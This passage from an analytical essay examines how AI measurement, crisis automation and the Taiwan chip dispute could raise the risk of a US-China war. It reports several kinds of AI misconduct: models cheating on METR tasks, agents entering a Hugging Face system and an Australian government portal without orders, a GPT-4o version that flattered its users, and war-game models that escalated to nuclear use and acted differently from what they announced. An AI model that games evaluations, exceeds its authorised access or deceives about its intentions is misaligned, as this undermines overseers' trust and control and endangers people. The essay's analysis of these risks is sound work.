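| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
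| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It instead based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its competitors on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon of leading models had been doubling every four months. At that pace, the gap between the estimates of 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 18 months of progress. One decision about scoring can therefore change the estimate by nearly three times America's lead over China, if that lead is six or seven months.

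Part of the problem is that METR has few long tasks. It expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took humans eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these estimates could make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Outsiders may therefore be able to estimate how fast AI is improving more accurately than how capable it is.

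A deeper problem, according to *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), is that AI capability has no unit that represents the same amount everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. A test can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. A rival government needs to know the size of the gap, because it might accept a small American lead but attack to prevent a decisive one.

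Experts with good access to AI models have underestimated them, and may have overestimated them too. Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, however, Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than in METR's tests.

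Developers don't fully understand their own position either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that some staff said in informal polls that AI let them work up to 12 times faster, and that METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if Chinese intelligence stole everything METR saw, it might still not know how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

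### Overrating one's own AI

Leaders can overrate their own AI power, overrate a rival's or underrate a rival's. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers, so any of these mistakes is easy to make.

A government that overrates its own AI may start a war because it expects to win quickly. In the Brookings essay, Michael O'Hanlon gives several examples of such overconfidence. In 1941 Hitler sent German troops deep into the Soviet Union without winter coats. In 2003 the Bush administration hoped that precision weapons would make Iraq a "cakewalk". It overthrew Saddam Hussein quickly, but the war went on for years. O'Hanlon concludes that a partial advantage in AI will not make victory quick or predictable either.

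On the first day of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia landed airborne troops at an airfield near Kyiv while armoured columns drove towards the city. It apparently planned to replace the Ukrainian government within days, but by early April it had withdrawn from the area around Kyiv, and a long war followed. O'Hanlon suggests that Vladimir Putin perhaps expected something almost as easy as the seizure of Crimea in 2014, though outsiders can only infer what he expected.

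Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that a major power can still start a war on a bad estimate of its own strength, but new technology had little to do with the mistake. Russia misjudged how hard Ukrainians would fight and how well its own army could coordinate a large attack. American officials, who had excellent intelligence on the Russian forces, reportedly also thought Kyiv might fall within days. Both governments could count the tanks, but they misjudged morale, training and supply. A government that relies on AI will have to estimate all of these in addition to the AI's capabilities.

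The Crimean precedent may be the closest parallel to AI, because a government whose AI-guided forces had beaten a weak opponent might expect to beat a strong one too.

O'Hanlon's examples are mostly wars that went badly for the overconfident side, so we can't use them to estimate how often such confidence is justified. He accepts that some wars are quick. Israel defeated three neighbours in six days in 1967, and in 1991 an American-led coalition with far better technology drove Iraq out of Kuwait after a ground campaign of about 100 hours. His warning concerns only partial leads, since a decisive strategic advantage would by definition be an exception. But a leader who has never fought with advanced AI can't easily tell which kind of lead they have.

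### Overrating the rival's AI

Overrating a rival leads to fear and haste. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap", and the United States accelerated its own missile programmes. In September 1961, helped by satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still too high.

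Technology companies also have reasons to boast, because impressive claims attract investors and customers. If Chinese officials took such claims from American companies literally, they might cut safety work to catch up, or consider sabotage.

The effect of overestimating a rival's AI depends on whether the mistake is about what the rival has today or what it will have soon. Beijing has reason to avoid a fight if it thinks American AI is already very strong, but reason to fight at once if it thinks American AI is weak now and will be overwhelming in two years. Trying to deter a rival by boasting about AI that is still a few years away is therefore dangerous.

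### Underrating the rival's AI

A government that underrates its rival may ignore its warnings. In October 1950, during the Korean War, China warned through India's ambassador that it would intervene if American troops entered North Korea. American leaders thought China was bluffing, partly because they had a low opinion of its army. The troops went north, and within weeks a huge Chinese force was driving them back. The two countries then fought for more than two years, although neither had wanted a war with the other at the start of 1950.

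Similarly, Washington could dismiss a threat that Beijing meant to carry out if it believed Chinese AI was too weak to do serious damage to American networks. In the bargaining model, when two states disagree about who would win a war, there may be no settlement that both would accept. They disagree more when either state overrates itself or underrates its rival.

Underrating can also keep the peace, but only until the government discovers its mistake.

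### Is a long race more dangerous than a fast one?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger of such mistakes is greatest in the years before AGI, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone". She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and repeatedly faced crises, in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that reaching AGI quickly would be safer, provided governments can follow one another's progress through published tests, computing power and other signs.

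Brundage draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks speed itself causes accidents and crises, because companies and governments cut corners when they hurry. In 2025 leading companies typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage doubts that better testing explains the change, because he would have expected it to reduce the number of models released with known or easily discovered faults. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

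Fast progress also gives leaders little time to think. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of work on deterrence and diplomacy. Brundage warns that AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months, so a frightened state might strike on incomplete information.

A faster race lowers the total risk of war only if it shortens the race by a larger factor than it raises the monthly risk. Suppose a slow race lasts ten years with a 0.1 percent risk of war each month, for a total risk of about 11 percent. If a fast race lasts three years and doubles the monthly risk to 0.2 percent, the total falls to about 7 percent, and Kreps is right. If the fast race instead raises the monthly risk to 0.5 percent, the total rises to about 17 percent, and Brundage is right.

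This assumes that the danger ends when AGI arrives, as Kreps hopes. But so far, AI has not become easier to judge as it has improved. The METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) finds that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. AGI might also arrive in one country well before the other, leaving the second with more to fear than before.

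The early Cold War cannot settle the dispute, because uncertainty was deep and technology was changing fast at the same time. Comparing developers under more and less competitive pressure would provide better evidence. Brundage's view would gain support if developers under more pressure had more serious accidents with equally capable models, and Kreps's would if outside estimates of leading models became more accurate as the models improved.

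The collection's editors add another test, whether competition makes openness less likely. If it does, the fast and open race that Kreps recommends may not be available. METR's work at Anthropic gives mixed evidence. Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access to its data despite fierce competition. It then removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Competition therefore kept other outsiders, including the Chinese government, from seeing evidence that one trusted group had seen.

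### When openness helps

Openness can reassure a government that overestimates its rival, but it can also alarm one that underestimates it. Suppose China would attack the American AI programme if it saw at least a 20 percent chance that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. The table shows how likely an attack is with and without full knowledge, assuming China's initial estimate is a fair one and the two sides cannot negotiate.

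| China's initial estimate | Chance of attack if it learns nothing more | Chance of attack if it learns the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% |

In the first row, openness prevents most attacks, because China usually learns that its fear was unfounded. In the second, China would have stayed calm without openness, which leads to an attack in the one case in ten where the danger is real. Kreps's argument is therefore strongest if governments overestimate what their rivals can do. For now, Chinese officials seem more sceptical than American ones that AGI will be decisive, so revealing an American breakthrough might make them more afraid.

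If China learned two years in advance that the United States might gain an AI advantage, it could negotiate or catch up instead of attacking. Disclosing AI progress steadily is therefore safer than revealing it suddenly, even when the news is bad for the rival.

The end of the missile gap shows that the same facts can reassure one side and frighten the other. The satellite photographs relieved Americans. But when Roswell Gilpatric, a senior defence official, announced in October 1961 that the United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union, Khrushchev learned that his bluff had failed. Some historians think this helped persuade him to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

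Governments would also have to believe what they were shown. A state may reveal its strengths and hide its weaknesses to deter a rival, or hide its strengths to avoid provoking an attack. Developers' reports on themselves are not enough. In a May review, METR (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, which had relied in part on a small staff survey. Independent testers are better, but when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions. Beijing might doubt that, and Washington would have similar doubts about a Chinese tester working under Chinese law.

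Kreps admits that openness can be a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may be at a disadvantage if its rival stays secretive. She suggests small steps that states can check, such as tracking computing power and energy use. Brundage's proposals include advance notice of major new models and visits to each other's laboratories. These would reveal less than the scientific details companies want to protect, but they would also leave rivals largely unsure how capable the models are.

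### Spying

Spies can give a government information that its rival would never publish. A government may also find stolen documents more convincing than official statements, because the rival did not write them for foreign readers. Weak security at AI companies makes spying easier. A RAND study that Brundage cites found that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers.

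Spying can correct mistakes about intentions as well as capabilities. In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared a surprise nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, reported that the fear was real, and this seems to have encouraged Ronald Reagan to adopt a more conciliatory tone. But Soviet spying fed the fear, because Moscow had told its officers abroad to look for signs of an attack, and they reported such signs even when they did not believe in the danger themselves.

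AI makes spying more valuable and more provocative. A stolen model is better evidence of a rival's capabilities than a report about one, because the thief can test it. The thief can also use it, so each theft gives the victim a reason to tighten security and reveal less. Hackers who are only reading files may leave the same traces as hackers preparing to sabotage a training run. A government that found hackers in its leading laboratory's systems during a crisis might assume they were planning sabotage.

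Brundage thinks the United States and China might even want each other's most capable AI to be secure, much as each prefers the other's nuclear weapons to be well guarded, because thieves could pass stolen models to terrorists. Good security would then protect both countries from outsiders, but each would also know less about the other's AI. If they agreed to notify each other about their AI, they could replace some of the information they had gained by spying, though probably not the most reassuring kind, which is evidence the rival did not choose to provide.

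### Could AI improve leaders' estimates?

Kreps hopes that AGI will correct the mistakes that earlier AI causes. A government could use it to simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and to notice risks in its own plans. Rivals could build separate systems but agree on some common assumptions and formats, so that their forecasts would be easier to compare. This hope has some basis, since Pruet and colleagues say that in the year before their paper AI had learned to forecast world events about as accurately as experts.

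But judging a rival's secret programme is harder than most forecasting, because there are few past cases to learn from and the rival may plant false evidence. It also calls for judgement, where AI is still weaker. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. AI is not ready to tell a president what China's AI can do, because it cannot yet design a good test of another AI.

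Still, forecasts might prevent some wars even if they are inaccurate. If Washington and Beijing both put the American chance of winning at 60 percent when it is really 40, they can still reach a settlement, because they agree about the odds. Kreps similarly says that the sameness of AI output, which people dislike in the arts, could be an advantage between armed rivals. But two systems are likely to agree only if they start from similar information, and each government would probably give its own system the secrets it was hiding from the other.

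## AI advice and automation in a crisis

A government that misjudges its rival in peacetime may have months to discover the mistake, but in a crisis it may have only minutes and will rely on its analysts and machines. Armed forces already use AI for much of this work. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say the Pentagon has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran, while nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat". So for now, AI is more likely to mislead leaders about ships and aircraft than to launch a nuclear weapon.

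### How a crisis could grow against both sides' wishes

Suppose American and Chinese warships are facing each other near a disputed reef, and neither government wants a war. The crisis could still grow like this:

1. Chinese AI detects American aircraft moving in a pattern that often comes before an attack. The aircraft are only there to protect the ships.
2. China moves its missile launchers out of their bases so that they are harder to hit.
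3. American AI spots the launchers, lists them as targets within minutes and predicts that they will be out of sight in half an hour.
4. American commanders now fear that China is about to fire, and that their best chance to stop it will soon be gone.
5. An automated defence on one side shoots down a drone, and a system on the other side fires back before either president hears about it.

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, says that AI speeds up decisions and improves warning and targeting, but may also raise the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation.

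AI can give leaders more time to decide by speeding up their own side's warning, or less time by speeding up a rival's attack. Suppose missiles take 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need 10 minutes to confirm a warning, which leaves 20 minutes to decide. If AI confirms the warning in 2 minutes, leaders have 28. But if AI also helps the rival's weapons arrive within 15 minutes, leaders have only 13.

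Leaders with little time are likely to accept a machine's advice, especially if it has usually been right. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that officials might carry out a model's proposals with little thought, which would in effect put the model in charge. Many experts also fear that false or corrupted data could "poison" the systems that inform nuclear decisions, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* in Arms Control Today. A president with ten minutes to decide could not check thousands of satellite images for such errors.

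Automated responses add a different problem, because two programs that each follow a sensible rule can together produce an absurd result. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for a biology book about flies. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the competitor's, and the other set its price slightly below the competitor's. Each round raised the prices by about 27 percent, and the higher one passed $23 million before a person noticed.

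Automated weapons could interact in the same way. If each side's system answers an attack with 10 percent more force than it received, the violence grows almost sevenfold after each side has replied ten times, whereas it shrinks to about an eighth if each answers with 10 percent less. Each side chooses only its own rule and has to guess the other's, so neither can test beforehand how the two systems will interact. Stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices fall too fast, but two hostile armies have no shared authority that can stop the fighting.

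### What language models have done in war games

Rivera and colleagues put language models from 2023 in charge of imaginary countries to see how they would handle a crisis. In each game, one model controlled eight nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 kinds of action that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten games for each combination of five models and three opening situations (peace, an invasion and a cyberattack). They scored every action, from −2 for calming the situation to 60 for using nuclear weapons.

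No model de-escalated significantly during the games. In the peaceful opening, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, and about 0.2 percent of its actions were nuclear attacks, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7 percent of its actions. This suggests that training matters a great deal, though that version was also worse at following instructions. All five models are now obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept.

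In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a leader's choice with a more violent one, and only that leader knew it was an accident.

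| What Payne measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Games in which a model used battlefield nuclear weapons | 95% |
| Games in which a model at least threatened an all-out nuclear strike | 76% |
| Times a model reached all-out nuclear war | 3, of which 2 by accident |
| Times the rival became less aggressive after a nuclear threat or attack | 25% |
| Times a model chose any of the eight concessions on offer | 0 |

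GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the situation. In games without a deadline, it showed restraint and lost all four games against the other models. In games with a fixed end, it escalated much further and won six of eight. In one of these, it chose nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, but an accident turned them into all-out war. Payne suspects that safety training gives a model a high threshold for violence, which the prospect of certain defeat can overcome. This is plausible, but four and eight games are small samples. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the change.

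The games also suggest that rivals may still fight even if their AI systems think alike and understand each other well. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear threats, while two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but at higher levels of violence it went further than announced in 60 to 70 percent of its choices.

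### What the games say about real leaders

The 95 percent figure describes Payne's game and does not estimate the chance that a government with AI advisers would use nuclear weapons. No people played the game, so we do not know how often they would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules. Those rules encouraged boldness, since every game ended with a winner and in some scenarios leaders were told that the opportunity might not come again. Neither a model nor a human player loses anything they care about when they lose a city in a game, but a human player can at least imagine the loss.

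In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared how models and national security experts responded to the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive and reacted strongly to how the researchers framed the scenario. But these were older models too, and there seems to be no similar comparison with the leading models of 2026.

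War games are better at revealing specific faults in an AI adviser than at predicting wars. For example, the models in Payne's games never made concessions, although real crises often end with one. Kennedy settled the Cuban missile crisis partly by agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey, and an adviser that never suggested giving anything up would not have offered him that option. This fault may be easy to reduce, since Rivera and colleagues say that different instructions or training could make their agents more or less aggressive. An official could also ask the model for three possible concessions, but would first have to know that it tends to leave them out.

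### The false alarm of 1983

Automated systems gave false warnings of nuclear attack long before language models existed. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations with Washington were terrible, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the system because it was new. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning.

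Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so we can't say he alone prevented a war. But he had time to think, and he knew something about American strategy that the satellite data did not include.

A more accurate system would have given fewer false alarms, but people would also have trusted each alarm more. The table shows the chance that an alarm is real when a system detects 99 percent of real attacks. It assumes that the chance of an attack is one in 100,000 on a quiet day and one in 1,000 on a crisis day.

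| | False alarm on one day in 1,000 | False alarm on one day in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 1% | 9% |
| Day of crisis | 50% | 91% |

Suppose also that a leader would launch only if at least 80 percent sure of an attack. An alarm from the less accurate system would never be enough on its own, but an alarm from the better system would be enough during a crisis. In a crisis that lasted a month, the better system would have about a 0.3 percent chance of producing a false alarm. Better AI could therefore make a mistaken launch possible because leaders would trust it more. Leaders are safest when enough of their weapons would survive an attack to retaliate later, because they then don't have to act on an alarm at all.

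### "Dead hand" and automated threats

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, better known as "dead hand", to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the Soviet leadership. Under certain conditions, the system could pass the authority to launch to a lower-ranking operator, according to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*. A Soviet leader who trusted Perimeter had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because waiting would not prevent retaliation.

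Rendall and colleagues treat "dead hand" as a precedent for automating launch decisions, but it is a better precedent for delegating them, since a person still had to act. They also note that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Such a state may fear that its leaders will not survive a first strike, and an automated system is cheaper than a fleet of submarines.

States might also automate a threat to make it more convincing. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz asked more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 citizens to imagine that Russia had attacked Estonia and was threatening a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. Some participants imagined that people controlled the weapons, while others imagined that a machine would launch them as soon as it detected an intervention. Fakti.bg reports that the automated threat made citizens over 13 percent more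 likely to believe Russia would use nuclear weapons, and made members of parliament about 9 percent more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effect moderate.

In the auction described earlier, a government that values winning a dispute at 30 and a nuclear war at −1,000 will accept a risk of war of up to about 3 percent. It will therefore stand firm against a human rival it thinks is 2 percent likely to carry out a threat, but give way to a machine it thinks is 4 percent likely to do so. The machine wins the dispute for its owner only by making nuclear war more likely, and it could also launch because of a fault or a hacker. A state might therefore prefer to claim that it has such a machine without building one, and its rival would have to decide whether to treat the claim as a bluff.

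### Promises to keep humans in control

Most nuclear-armed states have said that people will control their nuclear weapons. The table is based on the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

| State | What it has said |
|---|---|
| United States | A human will take part in "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use (2022, repeated in May 2026) |
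| United Kingdom | Human political control of its nuclear weapons "at all times" (2022) |
| France | Joint commitment with the United States and Britain (2022), noted again in 2026 |
| China | Joint statement with the United States on human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) |
| Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons (2026) |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" (2026) |
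| Pakistan | Supports the principle and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |
| Israel and North Korea | No statement listed |

These promises are fairly believable because few leaders would want to hand their greatest power to a machine. But the Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or limits for how AI may be used in nuclear operations, and no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. The American wording covers the information a president receives as well as the final decision, while the joint statement with China mentions only the decision. A president who had three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would satisfy the joint statement. It matters more whether anyone in the chain would have the time and knowledge to doubt the machine, as Petrov did.

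Governments have been less willing to agree on a common text. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over the command and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained. The United States and Russia voted against it, perhaps partly because it covers far more than the decision to launch.

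In November 2026, Russia, China and the US were in Shenzhen discussing an agreement on human control over nuclear AI, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*. But the declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued there on 19 November does not mention AI, as the Greek site Newsbomb points out in *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026). The declaration repeats that nobody can win a nuclear war and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the leaders set no date for it, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

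### When an AI agent acts without orders

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, could start a confrontation even if every government kept its promises, because it may enter computers that nobody told it to touch. OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face in July 2026, and that year an agent also got into an Australian government portal without orders. Hugging Face is an American company and Australia is an American ally, so neither had much reason to suspect an attack by Washington.

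Suppose an American company's AI agent entered a Chinese military network during the standoff at the reef. Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American servers and might take it for the start of an attack on their communications. Security analysts usually distinguish a threat, such as a hostile state, from the weakness it exploits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) points out that very autonomous AI may blur this distinction, because poor oversight could turn the AI itself into a threat.

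Washington could explain the mistake, perhaps over the incident line it has agreed on with Beijing. But it would give the same explanation if it had ordered the attack. To be believed, it would have to stop the agent quickly and show the records of the company's instructions to the agent, which the company might want to keep secret. As such incidents become more common, both honest and dishonest explanations will be easier to believe. A state's hackers could make an attack look like the work of a runaway agent.

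Most incidents would not lead to war. Suppose AI agents enter foreign government computers 50 times a year, one in 50 of those computers is military, and major powers are in a serious crisis for two weeks of the year. An agent would then enter a military system during a crisis about once in 26 years. With ten times as many incidents, this would happen every two or three years, though most of these cases would probably not lead to fighting.

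### Do wars start by accident?

Some scholars think the danger of accidental war is exaggerated. The historian Geoffrey Blainey examined wars since 1700 in *The Causes of War* (1973) and argued that governments had chosen to fight them, and that the unintended part was usually the war's length or their own defeat. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg made a similar case in his Foreign Affairs essay *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), arguing that a mishap does not force anyone to fight and that leaders who want to avoid a war can usually keep a mishap from growing into one.

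Accidents between nuclear powers support this view. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days, but the two governments settled the matter with a carefully worded letter of regret. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. Pakistan protested but did not fire back.

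This record is reassuring, but it does not rule out a moderate risk. Suppose nuclear powers have had 30 serious accidents, and each carried a 5 percent chance of war. The chance of avoiding war all 30 times would still have been about 21 percent. Payne similarly argues that the taboo on nuclear weapons may look stronger than it is, because we have only seen crises that ended without their use. Leaders in these cases also had time to learn what had happened. Automated systems that respond within seconds would leave leaders less time.

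Blainey's argument also allows that a leader may choose war because of a false belief. If Petrov's superiors had believed the satellite warning and launched, they would have done so deliberately. If Blainey is right, a drone that fires by mistake is less dangerous than an AI adviser that wrongly convinces a president that the enemy is about to attack.

### Could AI be a calmer adviser?

A good AI adviser could also prevent such a mistake, because frightened people misread evidence too. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian passenger jet over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, says the ship's radar and fire-control system wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter. The Navy's inquiry put more of the blame on the crew. The system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members under stress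 reported it descending towards the ship. An AI that pointed out the contradiction might have saved the passengers.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that AI could help with nuclear safety, planning and maintenance, and could strengthen human oversight if people keep control of critical decisions. For example, one system might assess a warning while another looks for reasons it might be false. The second should use different data where possible, because otherwise both might make the same mistake.

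But calm can also be a disadvantage. Payne notes that intense fear shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev responded to the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and suggests that models may treat nuclear weapons as ordinary tools partly because they do not feel this fear. In earlier work that Rendall and colleagues cite, he argued that an AI expecting everyone to behave rationally might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided during the crisis.

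Governments might also choose the wrong AI adviser. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model and lost every game against the others, while Claude Sonnet 4 escalated steadily and won all of its games. An army that picked its AI by its record in such games would choose the more aggressive model. Its rival would have the same reason to choose one, and the two systems might end up advising opposing sides in a real crisis, which could leave both countries worse off. To avoid this, governments would have to judge an adviser by how often both sides survive its games as well as how often it wins.

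## Taiwan and wars that start between smaller states

An AI adviser can make a crisis worse only after something else has started it. Between the United States and China, the most likely cause is probably a dispute older than AI. China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of 23 million people, and the two powers could agree completely on keeping AI under human control without settling who governs the island.

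### What each side wants

Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, although the Communist Party has never controlled it, as *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan* (Yang, 2026) notes. Beijing says it needs unification to achieve "national rejuvenation" by 2049. It would prefer to unify without force, according to an American intelligence report described in *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). Taiwan's government says only the island's people can decide their future. The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan and has long declined to say whether it would fight to defend the island, but it sells Taiwan weapons so that it could hold out until help arrived.

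Peace has lasted because Taiwan governs itself without formally declaring independence, and China claims the island without attacking it. Neither has everything it wants, but each has so far preferred this to war. That could change if either side came to believe that waiting would weaken its position. Beijing still seems to hope its position will improve. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reports that some Chinese officials think Taiwan's 2028 election might bring in a friendlier government. Chinese leaders could lose patience if they thought that, within a few years, American AI would make the island impossible to take. AI could also lead them to wait longer if they expected their own forces to improve faster.

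Cooperation on AI could make the dispute over Taiwan more dangerous. Since May 2026 Donald Trump has held back a $14 billion Taiwan arms package, which he calls a "negotiating chip". If Washington gave up such sales in return for Chinese help with AI safety, both powers might gain, but Beijing might also conclude that the United States would not fight for Taiwan. If Beijing were wrong, the result could be a war that neither power wanted.

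### How much the world depends on Taiwan's factories

Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the world's advanced chips, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade and Economic Relations* (2026). Most come from one company, TSMC, which manufactures chips that Nvidia and others design. AI has made this work much more valuable. BGR's *Not South Korea, Not The US* reports that high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 51 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2024.

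The United States is trying to reduce its dependence on Taiwanese chips. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, which will pay for ten factories. The first already makes 4-nanometre chips (smaller numbers mean newer generations), and the second should begin mass production of 3-nanometre chips in late 2027. But when all ten are finished, only about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips will be in America, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Course à l'IA* (2026).

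Trump has claimed that the expansion will bring America's share of the chip market to 50 percent. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied that TSMC had announced 16 plants in Taiwan, some already under construction, and that the United States could never build as many (TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026)). Taiwan has a political reason to keep its lead. Few countries formally recognise the island, and it uses its chips to win support abroad (The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026)).

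### Would the factories deter an attack or invite one?

In a 2001 book, the journalist Craig Addison called Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield". The factories might protect the island in two ways. China buys Taiwanese chips, so a war that destroyed the factories would hurt China. America needs the chips even more, which gives it a reason to defend the island.

Export controls weaken the first kind of protection, because China has less to lose if it already cannot buy the best chips. If it also sees AI as a contest with America, it may count American losses as a gain. The table uses invented numbers to show how the shield could then become a motive for war. In this example, each unit of American loss is worth 0.3 units to Beijing.

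| Situation | China's loss if the factories stop | America's loss | Net loss to Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| China can buy the best chips | 40 | 60 | 40 − 18 = 22 |
| Export controls cut China off | 10 | 60 | 10 − 18 = −8 |
| Controls remain, and a third of America's supply moves to Arizona | 10 | 40 | 10 − 12 = −2 |

The factories deter an attack in the first row and make one slightly more attractive in the second. In the third row, new factories in Arizona reduce what China could gain by denying chips to America, but they also give America less reason to fight for Taiwan.

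China is somewhere between the first two rows. Its share of Taiwan's exports fell from 42.3 percent in 2021 to 23 percent in 2025, though these figures cover all goods and China remains Taiwan's largest trading partner. The Congressional Research Service reports that Chinese companies have also evaded the controls by using intermediaries to have chips made at TSMC, including Huawei's Ascend AI processor. Still, the commission that advises Congress on China found in November 2026 that Chinese companies had far less computing power than American ones, mainly because of the controls (UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026)). If China starts making most of its own AI processors, it will have even less to lose.

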